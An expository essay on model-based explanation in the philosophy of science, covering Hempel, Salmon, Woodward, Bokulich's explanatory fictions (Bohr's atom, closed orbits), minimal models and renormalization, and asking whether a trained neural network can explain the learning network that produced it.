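# Model-based explanation in science, and whether a trained neural network can explain the network that produced it

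## Explanation, scientific models and trained networks

In the philosophy of science, a model explanation is one that appeals essentially to a scientific model of the thing explained. The model may be a set of equations, a computer simulation or a simplified picture of a mechanism. It nearly always contains idealizations, which are deliberate falsehoods such as a frictionless plane or an infinite population. For example, biologists explain why crows drop walnuts from about three metres up by calculating the height that best balances the effort of flying higher against the better chance of cracking the shell. This model belongs to a family that describes infinitely large populations reproducing asexually. Real crows live in finite populations and reproduce sexually, yet the calculation does seem to explain the three metres, and philosophers disagree about how it does so. *Models and Explanation*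 (Bokulich, 2017) surveys such models and the debates about them.

Engineers also use the word "model" for a neural network that has been trained on data. Neural networks are the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, and they often work well for reasons their makers cannot give. Grimsley (2020), in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the philosophy of model explanation could help with these systems. The answer depends a good deal on what an explanation is.

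### What counts as an explanation

Philosophers divide an explanation into the explanandum, which is what needs explaining, and the explanans, which is what explains it. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) uses the stock example that a window shattered (explanandum) because someone threw a rock at it (explanans). Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, applied both words more strictly, to sentences, so the explanandum would be the sentence describing the broken window rather than the window itself. Most later writers are less strict about this, which does little harm.

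Many true statements explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species perfectly without explaining why it looks as it does. A theory of explanation has to identify what an explanation includes that such a description lacks.

Carl Hempel's answer was that we explain an event by deriving it from laws. When a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, for example, the mercury first drops and then rises. It drops because the heat reaches the glass first, and the tube expands and leaves more room inside. Then the mercury warms and rises, because it expands much more than glass does. Hempel and Oppenheim separated the particular facts in this account (a glass tube, partly full of mercury, in hot water) from the general laws (how glass and mercury expand, how slowly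 glass conducts heat). Together the facts and laws form the explanans, which explains the event if the event follows from it logically, the derivation needs the laws, observation or experiment could test the explanans, and the explanans is true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the explanans. They decided against this because an explanation could then be correct in one decade and incorrect in the next, when it had actually been wrong all along. They also held that explanation and prediction have the same form, so anyone who had the explanans in time could have predicted the event.

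The best-known objection to this view is Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example. Light travels in straight lines, so a pole of height *h*, with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon, casts a shadow of length *s* = *h* / tan θ. With the sun at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole has a ten-metre shadow. This derivation explains the length of the shadow, but the same equation also gives *h* = *s* tan θ, so anyone who measures the shadow can derive the height of the pole from true premises and the same law. Nobody thinks that the pole is ten metres tall because its shadow is ten metres long, so an explanation can't be reversed the way this derivation can. Wesley Salmon added a case about relevance. No man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones takes them, so it follows that John Jones does not become pregnant. The argument is valid, but the pills are irrelevant to why he does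 not become pregnant.

Salmon thought that both examples pointed to causes. The pole causes the shadow and not the reverse, and to explain an event is to trace the causes that led to it and those that make it up. By 1984 he had defined a causal process as one that can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball travels with the ball. A distortion at one spot in a moving car's shadow vanishes as the shadow moves on, unless somebody keeps interfering, so the shadow is not a causal process. A causal interaction occurs when two causal processes meet and both are changed, as when two cars dent each other. This account gets the direction of explanation right for the flagpole, because light passes the pole on its way to the ground and nothing travels back from the shadow. It is less good at separating the properties that are relevant to an outcome from those that are not. A billiard ball carries both a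 smudge of chalk and its momentum, but only the momentum affects where the next ball goes.

James Woodward's view handles relevance more directly. He holds that an explanation must answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions about the phenomenon it explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with a long straight wire that carries an even electric charge. The strength of the field at a distance *r* is λ / (2πε₀*r*), where λ is the charge per unit length and ε₀ is a constant of nature. A physicist derives the formula from Coulomb's law and the shape of the wire, which is roughly what Hempel's account requires. The same method also gives the field that would exist if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a plate. Doubling the charge would double the field, but painting the wire green would not change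 it, so the colour has no place in the explanation.

This pattern, how the explanandum would have differed had the cited factors been different, is called counterfactual dependence. Woodward tests for it by intervention, meaning a change to one factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor. Sawing the flagpole in half halves its shadow, but washing out the shadow with a lamp leaves the pole's height unchanged. Taking away John Jones's pills would not make him pregnant. Woodward does not require strict laws. The rule that a spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch fails when the spring is stretched too far, but it can still explain because it correctly describes the effect of stretching the spring more or less within that limit.

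Much of the later work on models starts from Woodward's account. Bokulich, for example, also requires a model explanation to answer what-if questions, but she does not require the dependence to be causal.

### How can a false model explain?

Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that explanations be true is hard to reconcile with the crow example. Reiss (2012), in *The explanation paradox*, described the difficulty using three claims about economics: economic models are false, they nevertheless explain, and only true accounts explain. Many people accept all three, but the claims cannot all be true. Reiss found none of the usual solutions convincing and concluded that the paradox was "genuine and likely to stay".

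Each of his critics gave up a different claim. Northcott and Alexandrova (2013), in *It's just a feeling*, denied that economic models explain at all and tried to account for the mistaken impression that they do. Sugden (2013), in *How fictional accounts can explain*, accepted that the models are both false and explanatory but dropped the requirement that explanations be true. He argued that a fictional world can explain the real one if the two are similar in the right way. Dropping that requirement still leaves a difficulty, as Aydinonat shows in *The puzzle of model-based explanation* when discussing Angela Potochnik. She accepts that explanations built on idealized models are not true but still requires them to depict real causal patterns. This raises the question of how an untrue model can get the causal pattern right, which is hardly easier to answer than the question she began with.

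A more popular approach is to separate the model's true parts from its false ones. Michael Strevens argues that an idealized model's explanation comes entirely from its true parts, while the false parts indicate what makes no difference. On his reading, the infinite population in the crow model indicates that chance effects of small numbers do not affect the height of the drop. Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober offer a similar test, on which an idealization is harmless if correcting it would hardly change the predicted value. This seems about right for the crows, but it is not obvious that it works for every model. Collin Rice objects that the mathematics of many models depends on false assumptions from the start, so nobody can remove the false parts and keep true parts that still explain. The dispute is hard to settle in general, and much depends on the particular model.

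In another reply to Reiss, *Genuineness resolved*, Grüne-Yanoff (2013) argued that some economic models might be true, and that many of the others were meant to explain only how something could have happened, not how it actually did. The distinction goes back to William Dray, who introduced how-possibly explanations in the 1950s for the study of history. Dray thought they fully answered a separate question by showing that an event "need not have caused surprise". Robert Brandon later treated the difference between how-possibly and how-actually explanations as one of evidence, so that the first gradually becomes the second as support grows. Carl Craver, who writes on mechanisms in neuroscience, requires a model to be detailed as well as true before he counts it as showing how something actually works.

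A more detailed explanation isn't necessarily better supported by evidence, as Bokulich shows with tiger bush, the striped vegetation of dry regions such as southwest Niger. Scientists have several idealized models of how the stripes form. The more loosely a model states the mechanism, the easier it is to establish that nature works that way. A more specific version may remain a guess even when everyone accepts the outline. Bokulich's view seems stronger than Craver's here, because a detailed explanation can be wrong in every detail. An explanation is how-actually if what it cites did produce the phenomenon being explained. Grimsley thinks computer systems that make weighty decisions about people require explanations of this kind.

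### Networks, training and trained models

A neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight (a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another), adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as "replace anything below zero with zero". The first layer receives the input, for example the brightness of every dot in a photograph. The last produces the output, which might be one score for "cat" and one for "dog". The layers between are called hidden layers, and a network with several of them is called deep. The numbers that the units compute while processing an input are called activations. They change with each input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training is over.

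Nobody writes the weights by hand. In supervised learning, the kind of training that Räz describes, engineers collect examples with the right answers attached, such as thousands of photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "dog". The weights begin as random numbers, so the first outputs are worthless. A formula called the loss turns the gap between the outputs and the right answers into a single number, which is large when the network does badly. Then comes gradient descent. For each weight *w*, the computer calculates how steeply the loss *L* would rise if *w* rose slightly, and moves *w* a small step the other way:

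new *w* = *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η sets the size of the step. The computer adjusts all the weights at once and repeats this until the loss stops falling by much. Language models learn by the same procedure, except that the correct answer is the next word in the text. Engineers usually hold some examples back and test the network on them afterwards, because a network could do well on its training photographs by memorizing them.

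"Explaining the network" may therefore mean several things, and people often fail to say which. They may want to explain why the architecture, the layout of units and connections that engineers choose before training, suits photographs. They may be asking about the training process, and why gradient descent arrives at weights that also work on new photographs rather than weights that only memorize the old ones. They may want to know what the trained weights compute, and how they separate cats from dogs. Or they may want an explanation of a single output. A bank customer whose loan application was turned down by a network wants to know why, and may want to know in particular, as Räz puts the request, which slightly different application would have succeeded.

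The explanans can vary as well. Räz classifies explanations in machine learning by both the explanans, which does the explaining, and the explanandum, which is to be explained. The trained weights can be the explanans when the explanandum is the refusal of one loan, and the explanandum when someone asks what training put into them.

Grimsley uses two terms that are easy to confuse. His "deep neural network" is the architecture together with the training process, and a clearer name for it is the learning network. His "deep neural model" is the same architecture with the weights that training gave it, or the trained model. In his words, "the deep neural model is built with the deep neural network." The two have the same units and connections, but one learning network can produce different trained models. Training it on pictures of skin moles instead of pets will yield a different model, and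 even with the same pet pictures, different random starting weights will usually lead to different final weights.

### Opacity

A trained model needs explaining even though every part of it can be inspected. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that neural networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone with the file can look up every weight, even if there are billions. But readers of the file cannot connect the numbers with the things the model deals with. In a simple formula for the price of a house, with one coefficient for floor area and another for age, the coefficient for area is the price of an extra square metre, so a reader learns something about houses from it. A weight deep inside a network multiplies the activation of a unit, which is a mixture of many other activations, each of them also a mixture, and the weight generally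 doesn't correspond to any property of the things the model deals with.

A system is opaque in this sense when people can inspect every number in it and still not understand why it works. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, connect this with an older worry about computer simulations, which run through more steps than a person could follow in a reasonable time. Networks do too, but the people who build a simulation have usually written its equations and know what each term stands for, while the makers of a network specified only how it should learn and may not know which features of a photograph it responds to. Kathleen Creel distinguishes their ignorance of what rule the trained model follows from their ignorance of how the weights carry that rule out.

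More experiments do not automatically close these gaps. Anyone who has the weights can change one, run the model again and see what happens, which answers one what-if question of the kind Woodward describes. Even a million such answers could leave the experimenter without a general idea of what the output depends on. However, opacity is relative to the people who study a system, so it can lessen as they learn more.

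Grimsley observes that in the literature on model explanation, the model and the phenomenon are two different things, such as equations and the crows they describe. Training a network also produces a model, but from the very system that people want to understand. Grimsley asked whether the trained model (the explanans) could explain the learning network (the explanandum). He had doubts, mainly because the trained model itself needs explaining. A further question is how anyone would check such an explanation.

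## Bohr's atom and the electron orbits that do not exist

The crow model exaggerates something real by treating a finite population of crows as infinite. Some models in physics go further and include things that do not exist, such as definite paths along which electrons travel round an atom. Bokulich (2009), in *Explanatory Fictions*, argued that even these models can sometimes explain, and offered an account of how they do.

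Bokulich sets three conditions for a model-based explanation. First, it must make essential reference to a scientific model, so an explanation that would work equally well without the model does not qualify. Second, the model must correctly capture the counterfactual dependence of the phenomenon on other things, so that people can use it to answer what-if questions. Third, someone must supply a "justificatory step", an argument that shows where, and how far, people can trust the model to represent its target. She needs this last condition because very different processes can produce the same pattern, so a model may reproduce and even predict the pattern without having anything to do with why it occurs.

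The justificatory step can start from below or from above, and Niels Bohr's model of the atom needs both. Starting from below means removing the idealizations one at a time. Galileo, for example, treated the balls he rolled down slopes as free of friction, and anyone who wants a more accurate answer can add the friction back. Ernan McMullin, who described this procedure, insisted that each correction must come from theory. If modellers simply adjusted a number until the model fit the data, he counted that against the model, however well it then predicted. Starting from above means using a more comprehensive theory to show that the model is reliable within certain limits.

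### Bohr's model of hydrogen

Hydrogen in an electrical discharge glows, and a prism splits the glow into a few sharp lines of colour. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula that fits the visible ones. In modern notation the wavelength λ of the red line is given by

1/λ = *R*(1/2² − 1/3²)

where *R* is about 10.97 million per metre. The bracket comes to 5/36, so 1/λ is about 1.524 million per metre and λ is about 656 nanometres. Replacing the 3 with 4, 5 or 6 gives the other visible lines. Balmer's formula describes the lines very well but gives no reason for them, and *R* was simply the number that made it fit.

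Bohr proposed a reason in 1913. In his model the electron circles the nucleus much as a planet circles the Sun, and electrical attraction holds it in its orbit:

*mv*²/*r* = *Zke*²/*r*²

Here *m*, *v* and −*e* are the electron's mass, speed and charge, *r* is the radius of the orbit, *k* is the constant in Coulomb's law and *Z* is the number of protons in the nucleus, which is 1 for hydrogen. Bohr then added a rule for which the physics of his day gave no grounds. The electron's angular momentum, *mvr*, can only be a whole number *n* times a constant of nature, ħ. Together the two equations allow only certain orbits, with radius *n*²ħ²/(*Zmke*²) and energy

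*E* = −13.6 *Z*²/*n*² electronvolts

The electron gives off light only when it drops to a lower orbit, and the light carries away the difference in energy. A drop from the third orbit to the second releases 3.40 − 1.51 = 1.89 electronvolts, which corresponds to light of 656 nanometres. *R*, previously a fitted number, can now be calculated from the mass and charge of the electron, the speed of light and Planck's constant.

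The model also supports what-if questions. If the nucleus had twice the charge (*Z* = 2), the orbits would be half the size and every energy four times as large, so an electron dropping from the third orbit to the second should emit light at 164 nanometres, far into the ultraviolet. A helium nucleus has two protons, and a helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons does emit light at that wavelength.

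The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected in 1913 that the measured factor was about 4.0016, not exactly four. Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as immovable, but the electron's pull makes it wobble slightly, and a hydrogen nucleus wobbles more than a helium nucleus because it has only a quarter of the mass. Allowing for this gives 4.0016. This is the kind of justification from below that McMullin wanted, since the correction followed from ordinary mechanics and contained no values that Bohr could adjust to fit the measurement.

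Nobody can correct the orbits in the same way. According to quantum mechanics, which replaced Bohr's theory in the 1920s, an electron in an atom has no definite path. It has a wavefunction, from which physicists calculate the chance of finding it in any given place. Bohr's model also gives the electron one unit of angular momentum in hydrogen's lowest state, where quantum mechanics gives it none. No series of small adjustments turns the circular orbit into the wavefunction, so the justification for using the model must come from quantum mechanics itself. The Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, gives the same energies as Bohr's model for a single electron and a nucleus, which shows why the model works for hydrogen and ionized helium. Bohr's method gives the wrong energies for ordinary helium, which has two electrons that repel each other.

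Bokulich concludes that Bohr's model does explain the hydrogen lines, though perhaps less deeply than quantum mechanics does. Carl Craver and other philosophers who require the parts of a model to correspond to parts of a real mechanism would disagree. The case is awkward for those who want to credit only the true parts of a model, because Bohr derived the true dependence on nuclear charge from orbits that do not exist, and his derivation needs them. *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth* (Bokulich 2016) treats whether the true and false parts can be separated as a question to settle case by case, by looking at actual science.

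### Closed orbits in a magnetic field

Physicists went back to classical orbits decades after a better theory had replaced Bohr's, even though they knew that electrons do not follow them.

Each energy of light that an atom absorbs strongly appears as a peak in its absorption spectrum. Near the energy needed to pull an electron out of the atom, the peaks normally crowd together into a smooth curve. In the late 1960s, experimenters found that absorption by barium atoms in a strong magnetic field kept rising and falling even above this energy (Zorzato, *Fiction and Reality*, 2023). In the 1980s, physicists at Bielefeld measured hydrogen in such a field at much finer resolution, and the regular rise and fall seemed to give way to a random jumble of lines.

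The Bielefeld group then applied a Fourier transform, a calculation that separates a complicated curve into regular waves. The original curve plotted absorption against energy, so the transformed one has time along its axis. It had sharp peaks at particular times. Most of the large peaks fell at the times an electron obeying Newton's laws would take to leave the nucleus, loop through the magnetic field and return. Main and colleagues wrote in 1986, in a passage Bokulich quotes, that the regular features could be "physically rationalized and explained by classical periodic orbits of the electron".

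Du and Delos (1988), in *Effect of Closed Classical Orbits on Quantum Spectra*, worked out why the match occurs. When the atom absorbs light, the electron's wave spreads outwards from the nucleus. Beyond about 50 times the radius of Bohr's smallest orbit, the wave travels along the paths that classical electrons would take. The magnetic field bends these paths, and a few lead back to the nucleus, where the returning wave meets the outgoing one. The atom absorbs more light if crest meets crest and less if crest meets trough. For a path that takes a time *T*, raising the energy by *h*/*T* (where *h* is Planck's constant) shifts the returning wave by one cycle, so the peaks in the absorption are *h*/*T* apart.

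The Bielefeld field was 5.96 tesla, in which a free electron would circle once in about 6 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The shortest closed orbit in the atom takes two thirds as long, about 4 picoseconds, so the peaks are about a thousandth of an electronvolt apart. If the field were twice as strong, the orbit would take half as long and the peaks would be twice as far apart. The barium measurements do show the spacing growing with the field. In later experiments on hydrogen, described in *Recurrence Spectroscopy*, Main, Wiebusch and colleagues changed the field and the energy of the light together, in a proportion that keeps the classical orbits the same shape. They again found regular fluctuations that matched closed orbits.

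Du and Delos also state the limits of their method. They launched 6,501 imaginary electrons in different directions, found a few hundred orbits that closed within ten of the 6-picosecond periods, and kept the 65 with enough neighbouring paths returning alongside them to matter. They used quantum formulas near the nucleus, where the classical paths are no longer a good guide. They ignored very long orbits because these produce ripples too fine for the experiment to detect, and they did not claim that any one orbit corresponds to any one energy level. This is a good example of a justificatory step from above, since it gives both a reason to trust the orbits and the limits of that trust.

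An orbit that does not exist cannot cause anything, so Bokulich needs a kind of dependence other than causation. She distinguishes four kinds of model explanation by the source of the dependence. In a causal explanation, what the model represents produces the phenomenon, as when continents that have drifted apart leave matching coastlines. In a mechanistic one, the elements of the model are the working parts of the system. In a law-based one, the phenomenon follows from laws included in the model, much as Hempel required. In a structural one, the mathematics of a theory limits which objects, states or behaviours are possible, and the phenomenon depends on those limits. Bokulich treats both Bohr's atom and the closed orbits as structural. Her idea of structural explanation builds on a brief remark by Margaret Morrison about structural dependencies. It is the least familiar of the four kinds,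 and the one most of Bokulich's critics object to.

### Do the orbits explain, or only the mathematics?

Gordon Belot and Lina Jansson reviewed Bokulich's book on these cases in 2010. In their view, a physicist who calculates with closed orbits starts from quantum mechanics and proves theorems about approximate solutions. The theorems use some mathematics familiar from classical mechanics, but this does not bring classical physics into the explanation, any more than using a sine function brings in triangles.

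Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg had a similar disagreement. Bohr used classical orbits to explain why an atom makes some jumps between energy levels and not others, and he kept doing so long after he accepted that such orbits were impossible. Heisenberg called the connection between the orbits and the jumps a "purely formal result". Bokulich sides with Bohr. She holds that explanation is largely about understanding, and that physicists understand the spectrum better when they think of the mathematics as describing orbits. She adds that calculations using orbits are often as hard as the purely quantum ones, so physicists don't use them merely to save labour.

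Robert Batterman gives a different reply for rainbows, which physicists explain using light rays even though light is a wave and, strictly speaking, rays do not exist. He argues that without rays physicists would not know which details of the raindrops to put into their equations. But those details, such as the drop's shape and how strongly it bends light, are real, and it isn't clear why someone who thought only of waves could not find them. Bokulich's reply has a similar weakness. It shows that picturing an orbit helps physicists understand the spectrum, but Belot and Jansson could accept that and still deny that the orbit is part of what explains it.

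Belot and Jansson also asked what would stop Bokulich from accepting Ptolemy's astronomy as explanatory. Planets such as Mars sometimes appear to move backwards. Ptolemy placed the Earth at the centre and had each planet ride on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre moves round a larger one. The model gives the times of the backward loops, and changing the epicycle would change the loops, so it too seems to capture a dependence. Bokulich answered in *Distinguishing Explanatory from Nonexplanatory Fictions* (2012) that a subtle form of realism separates Bohr's orbits from Ptolemy's epicycles. Epicycles fail the justificatory step because present-day science does not accept them as an adequate representation of the solar system.

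King (2016) based his main objection in *On Structural Accounts of Model-Explanations* on this answer. If the justificatory step excludes Ptolemy's model, then the requirement about dependence seems redundant, and what counts as explanatory is whatever scientists currently accept. King tried two ways of making the requirement matter. One is to set a minimum number of what-if questions that a model can be used to answer. However, the planets in Ptolemy's model move continuously, so the model yields infinitely many answers, and any minimum would be arbitrary. The other is to compare models. Newton's astronomy can be used to answer every kind of question that Ptolemy's can and more, so it correctly ranks higher.

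The same comparison counts against Bokulich in one of her favourite cases, electrons confined in a stadium-shaped enclosure. A classical ball in the enclosure usually bounces about chaotically, but a few starting positions and directions make it repeat a simple path, such as a rectangle or a bow tie, indefinitely. The electron's wavefunction is concentrated along these paths, in patterns called scars. Bokulich argued that the classical paths give a deeper explanation of the scars than quantum mechanics alone. King points out that the Schrödinger equation also yields the scars, more accurately and for a wider range of conditions, so the quantum model answers more what-if questions.

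King seems right that the classical model is not deeper by this measure. It could still explain, since Bokulich allows one phenomenon to have several explanations, some deeper than others. The justificatory step is also not always just a report of current opinion, since Du and Delos gave a derivation that others can check. But a derivation alone would not exclude Ptolemy's model. Modern astronomers can show why it works as well as it does, since the epicycle of Mars largely reproduces the Earth's motion around the Sun.

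The dependence requirement may be more useful here than King allows, if we judge a model by whether its answers are correct rather than by how many it gives. If the Earth took longer to go round the Sun, the backward loops of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn would all change together. Nobody could learn this from Ptolemy's model, in which the Earth stands still and each planet has its own epicycle. But the closed-orbit model gives the right answer when experimenters change the magnetic field.

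### Justified by quantum mechanics, yet explanatory?

Schindler (2013), in *Explanatory fictions*, finds a tension between two of Bokulich's claims. She says that fictional models offer insight that quantum mechanics does not, which suggests that they explain independently of it. But she also says that quantum mechanics must justify them. As Zorzato summarizes the objection, once quantum mechanics has justified a model, the theory does all the explaining and the model is only a tool for calculation.

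Bokulich replies that Schindler uses "autonomous" in two senses, and that she never used the word herself. A model can give more physical insight than the full theory and still be justified by that theory, which answers the charge of inconsistency. Her reply does little to settle her disagreement with Belot and Jansson over whether the insight comes from the orbits or from the theory behind them.

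Schindler's other objection concerns the direction of explanation. Woodward's appeal to interventions rules out explaining a flagpole's height by its shadow, but Bokulich drops interventions to cover non-causal explanations. For example, in the late 1990s researchers studying lithium atoms in a strong electric field reconstructed the classical orbits from the measured spectrum. If the orbits and the spectrum determine each other, something else has to settle which explains the other.

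Bokulich rightly says that every account of non-causal explanation faces this problem, but that does not solve it. She also proposes a solution, which on King's reading again relies on the justificatory step, using current science to rule out shadows as relevant to the heights of flagpoles. Interventions provide an easier answer for part of the case. Experimenters can turn up the magnetic field and watch the peaks move apart, whereas blocking some of the light before it reaches the detector changes the recorded spectrum but not the field. So the field helps to explain the spectrum and not the reverse. This answer does not extend to the orbits, because experimenters cannot intervene on something that does not exist.

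### What the spectrum depends on, and why

The difference between the field and the orbits is central to Nguyen's criticism in *Do fictions explain?* (2020). Nguyen separates the question of why something happens from the question of why it depends on the factors it does, and calls the answers first-order and second-order explanations. He argues that Bokulich's examples conflate the two. For the atom, the first-order question is why the peaks have a certain spacing, and the answer is that the spacing depends on the strength of the magnetic field in a particular way. The field is real and the model gets the dependence right, so the explanation contains nothing false, although physicists used a fiction to reach it. The second-order question is why the spacing depends on the field in that way. Taken literally, the model gives the false answer that electrons travel round loops that take less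 time in a stronger field.

Some of Bokulich's own what-if questions are about the fictional orbits in Bohr's model, such as how the spectrum would change if they were elliptical instead of circular. Doubling the nuclear charge has a real counterpart in ionized helium, but real electrons have no orbits whose shape could change. The question about ellipses is therefore about the model, unless the ellipse represents something else in the atom.

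Nguyen thinks defenders of explanatory fictions therefore face a dilemma. If they take the model literally, it gives no second-order explanation, because it misdescribes what the dependence rests on. If they take it less literally, it may give one, but then it is no longer a fiction. A caricature with an enormous nose may represent its subject as nosy rather than as having an enormous nose. Similarly, a physicist who draws an electron's orbit may mean only that classical orbits approximate the electron's quantum behaviour, which is true.

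Bokulich blames much of the resistance to explanatory fictions on the view that explanations are things in the world, such as the rock that broke the window. On that view, an orbit that does not exist can't be an explanation. She holds that explanations are representations people construct, and that they succeed only when they give real insight into how the world is. Nguyen's argument works equally well on her view, since a representation can be wrong about why a dependence holds.

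Du and Delos's work fits the less literal reading. They describe a wave that leaves the nucleus and returns, and the orbits are the routes it travels. Zorzato reaches a similar position starting from scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world at least roughly as it is. On her account, a fictional model represents part of a physical situation at a suitable level of abstraction, so realists can accept its explanations without weakening their realism.

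How much a model explains may then depend on what its users know. Nguyen illustrates this with Newton's explanation of the tides, another of Bokulich's examples. In Newton's model, the Moon and the Sun both pull on the oceans, and the Sun's effect on the tides is about half the Moon's. The difference between high and low tide is large when the two line up and small when they are at right angles. According to general relativity, what Newton described as a force is actually the curvature of space and time. Nguyen imagines people who have found out that Newton's force does not exist but have not discovered relativity. They could still explain the changing tides by the positions of the Moon and the Sun. But in his view, they could not use Newton's model to explain why the tides depend on those positions, because they would not know what the force in the model stood for.

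## A toy fluid and the one-to-one sex ratio

Bohr designed his model to represent one kind of atom. Other models, which physicists call minimal models, reproduce the behaviour of many different systems while closely resembling none of them. Batterman and Rice (2014) argued in *Minimal Model Explanations* that most theories of explanation cannot account for minimal models. These theories, which they call common features accounts, all hold that a model explains because it correctly represents the relevant features, though they disagree about whether those features are the mechanism, the causes or the pattern of dependence. In Batterman and Rice's view, a minimal model explains because one can show separately that the details it omits or distorts make no difference to the behaviour. Their two main examples are a toy fluid and a calculation about the ratio of sons to daughters.

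### The lattice gas

The toy fluid is a computer program called the lattice gas automaton. Its particles sit on a flat grid where every site has six neighbours, and each particle has an arrow pointing towards one of them. The program repeats two steps, which *Simple Lessons from Complexity* (Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, 1999) compares to a square dance. First, every particle moves one site in the direction of its arrow. Then, wherever the arrows at a site cancel out, the program turns them all by 60 degrees.

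Suppose one particle arrives at a site from the left and another from the right. Their momenta add to zero, so both arrows turn, and one particle leaves upwards and to the right while the other leaves downwards and to the left. If the arrows at a site do not cancel, the particles pass through. Neither move changes the number of particles or their total momentum.

A single step of a lattice gas looks nothing like a fluid, but when programmers run thousands of particles for thousands of steps and average the motion over small regions, the averages flow as a fluid does. In 1989, Leo Kadanoff and two colleagues simulated a lattice gas flowing down a channel and found that it moved fastest in the middle and more slowly towards the walls, with the speeds forming a parabola. Water moving gently through a pipe has the same profile, although its molecules move in three dimensions, at many speeds and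 angles, and attract one another. Writing in *Physics Today*, Kadanoff called the lattice gas a "two-level system", with hopping particles on one level, a continuous flow on the other, and different laws for each.

Engineers calculate real flows with the Navier–Stokes equations, which treat a fluid as continuous and leave out its molecules. Goldenfeld and Kadanoff trace these equations to three basic ideas: locality, meaning that a particle affects only the particles near it; conservation, meaning that particles and momentum move around but never disappear; and symmetry, meaning that a fluid behaves the same way whichever direction it flows in.

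The lattice gas has locality and conservation by design. Symmetry is harder to achieve, because any grid has preferred directions. Wolfram Science's *Cellular automaton fluids* notes that the simplest rules have difficulties with symmetry, so its model uses a hexagonal grid instead of a square one. Six directions are enough to remove the grid's influence from the averaged flow, whereas on a square grid, with only four, the toy fluid flows differently along the grid lines than across them.

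According to Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, the program reproduces fluid flow only because its two moves respect locality, conservation and symmetry. That sounds very much like a common features account, which Batterman and Rice think leaves too much out. They want to know why fluid behaviour requires these three features, why the other details do not matter, and why such different fluids share the three features. In their view, explaining why the lattice gas is explanatory requires answering all three questions.

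### Fisher's sons and daughters

Many species produce about as many males as females. In 1930 the biologist Ronald Fisher explained this by counting grandchildren. Suppose a generation consists of 20 sons and 80 daughters, who together produce 160 children. Every child has one father and one mother, so the sons average 8 children each and the daughters 2. Parents can therefore expect four times as many grandchildren from a son as from a daughter. If a tendency to have sons is partly inherited, it will spread, and later generations will contain more males.

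As this happens, the advantage shrinks. With 40 sons and 60 daughters, sons average 4 offspring each and daughters about 2.7. With 50 of each, both average 3.2, and parents no longer gain by having one sex rather than the other. If sons become more common than daughters, parents gain by having daughters for the same reason, so the population tends to return to equal numbers.

The argument assumes that sons and daughters cost their parents the same. If a son needed twice as much food, parents could raise two daughters in place of one son, and sons would be worth having only if they averaged twice as many children. That would be so when there were half as many sons as daughters. More generally, if *C*ₘ and *C*𝒻 are the average costs of a son and a daughter, the share of daughters settles at

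*C*ₘ / (*C*ₘ + *C*𝒻)

With costs of 2 and 1 the share is two thirds, and with equal costs it is one half.

Fisher's model leaves out nearly everything about actual animals, including their size, their lifespan and how they find mates. Batterman and Rice treat these details as irrelevant, much like the shapes of molecules in the fluid case. But how a species mates sometimes does affect the sex ratio, and anyone who applies Fisher's model has to know when. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1967 that when brothers compete mainly with each other for mates, as they do in some parasitic wasps, mothers do best to have mostly daughters, even if sons take no more resources to raise.

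### Renormalization

For fluids, the separate demonstration that Batterman and Rice have in mind is renormalization, a technique for finding out which details of a system still matter on a large scale. It is easiest to follow in a simple model of a magnet, a grid of tiny arrows that point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, illustrates the method with a square of 81 arrows. The physicist divides the square into nine blocks of nine and replaces each block with a single arrow, which points the way most of the nine did. A lone down arrow among eight up arrows disappears. The physicist then shrinks the new grid to the old spacing, works out how strongly the new arrows must influence one another to give the same large-scale behaviour, and repeats the whole procedure. (A useful calculation needs far more than 81 arrows,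 of course.)

Two magnets might differ in how strongly each arrow affects the arrows two places away. If every round of the procedure halves the effect of this difference, less than a thousandth of it is left after ten rounds. Physicists call such a difference irrelevant. A difference that doubles with every round is relevant, and after ten rounds it is about a thousand times as large. Systems that differ only in irrelevant ways end up with the same description, called a fixed point because further rounds do not change it. All the systems that reach the same fixed point make up a universality class, and they behave alike on a large scale however much their details differ.

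The best-known evidence for universality comes from heating liquids under pressure. In a sealed vessel of water, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser as the temperature rises, until at 647 kelvin, the critical temperature, there is no longer any difference between them. Carbon dioxide reaches the same point at 304 kelvin. Just below the critical temperature *T*c, the difference in density between liquid and vapour follows the rule

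difference ∝ ((*T*c − *T*) / *T*c)^β

The exponent β is about a third for both substances, so coming eight times closer to the critical temperature halves the difference. Magnets lose their magnetism at their own critical temperature, and β is about a third for many of them too. In the arrow model, β depends on the number of dimensions. For a flat sheet of arrows it is 1/8, so halving the magnetism requires coming 256 times closer. Batterman thinks renormalization explains why β depends on the number of dimensions and on a system's symmetry, but not on what its molecules are like.

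Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, doubts that averaging over blocks can explain so much. Physicists apply this method to one representative model for each class, such as the grid of arrows. They do not apply it to carbon dioxide, xenon and iron in turn, so they have not shown that these substances reach the same fixed point. He prefers another version of renormalization, which starts from a general equation for an averaged quantity such as density or magnetism. Physicists can show that most of the terms anyone might add to that equation are irrelevant. Batterman objects that the general equation already leaves out the molecular details, so anyone who starts from it assumes that they don't matter.

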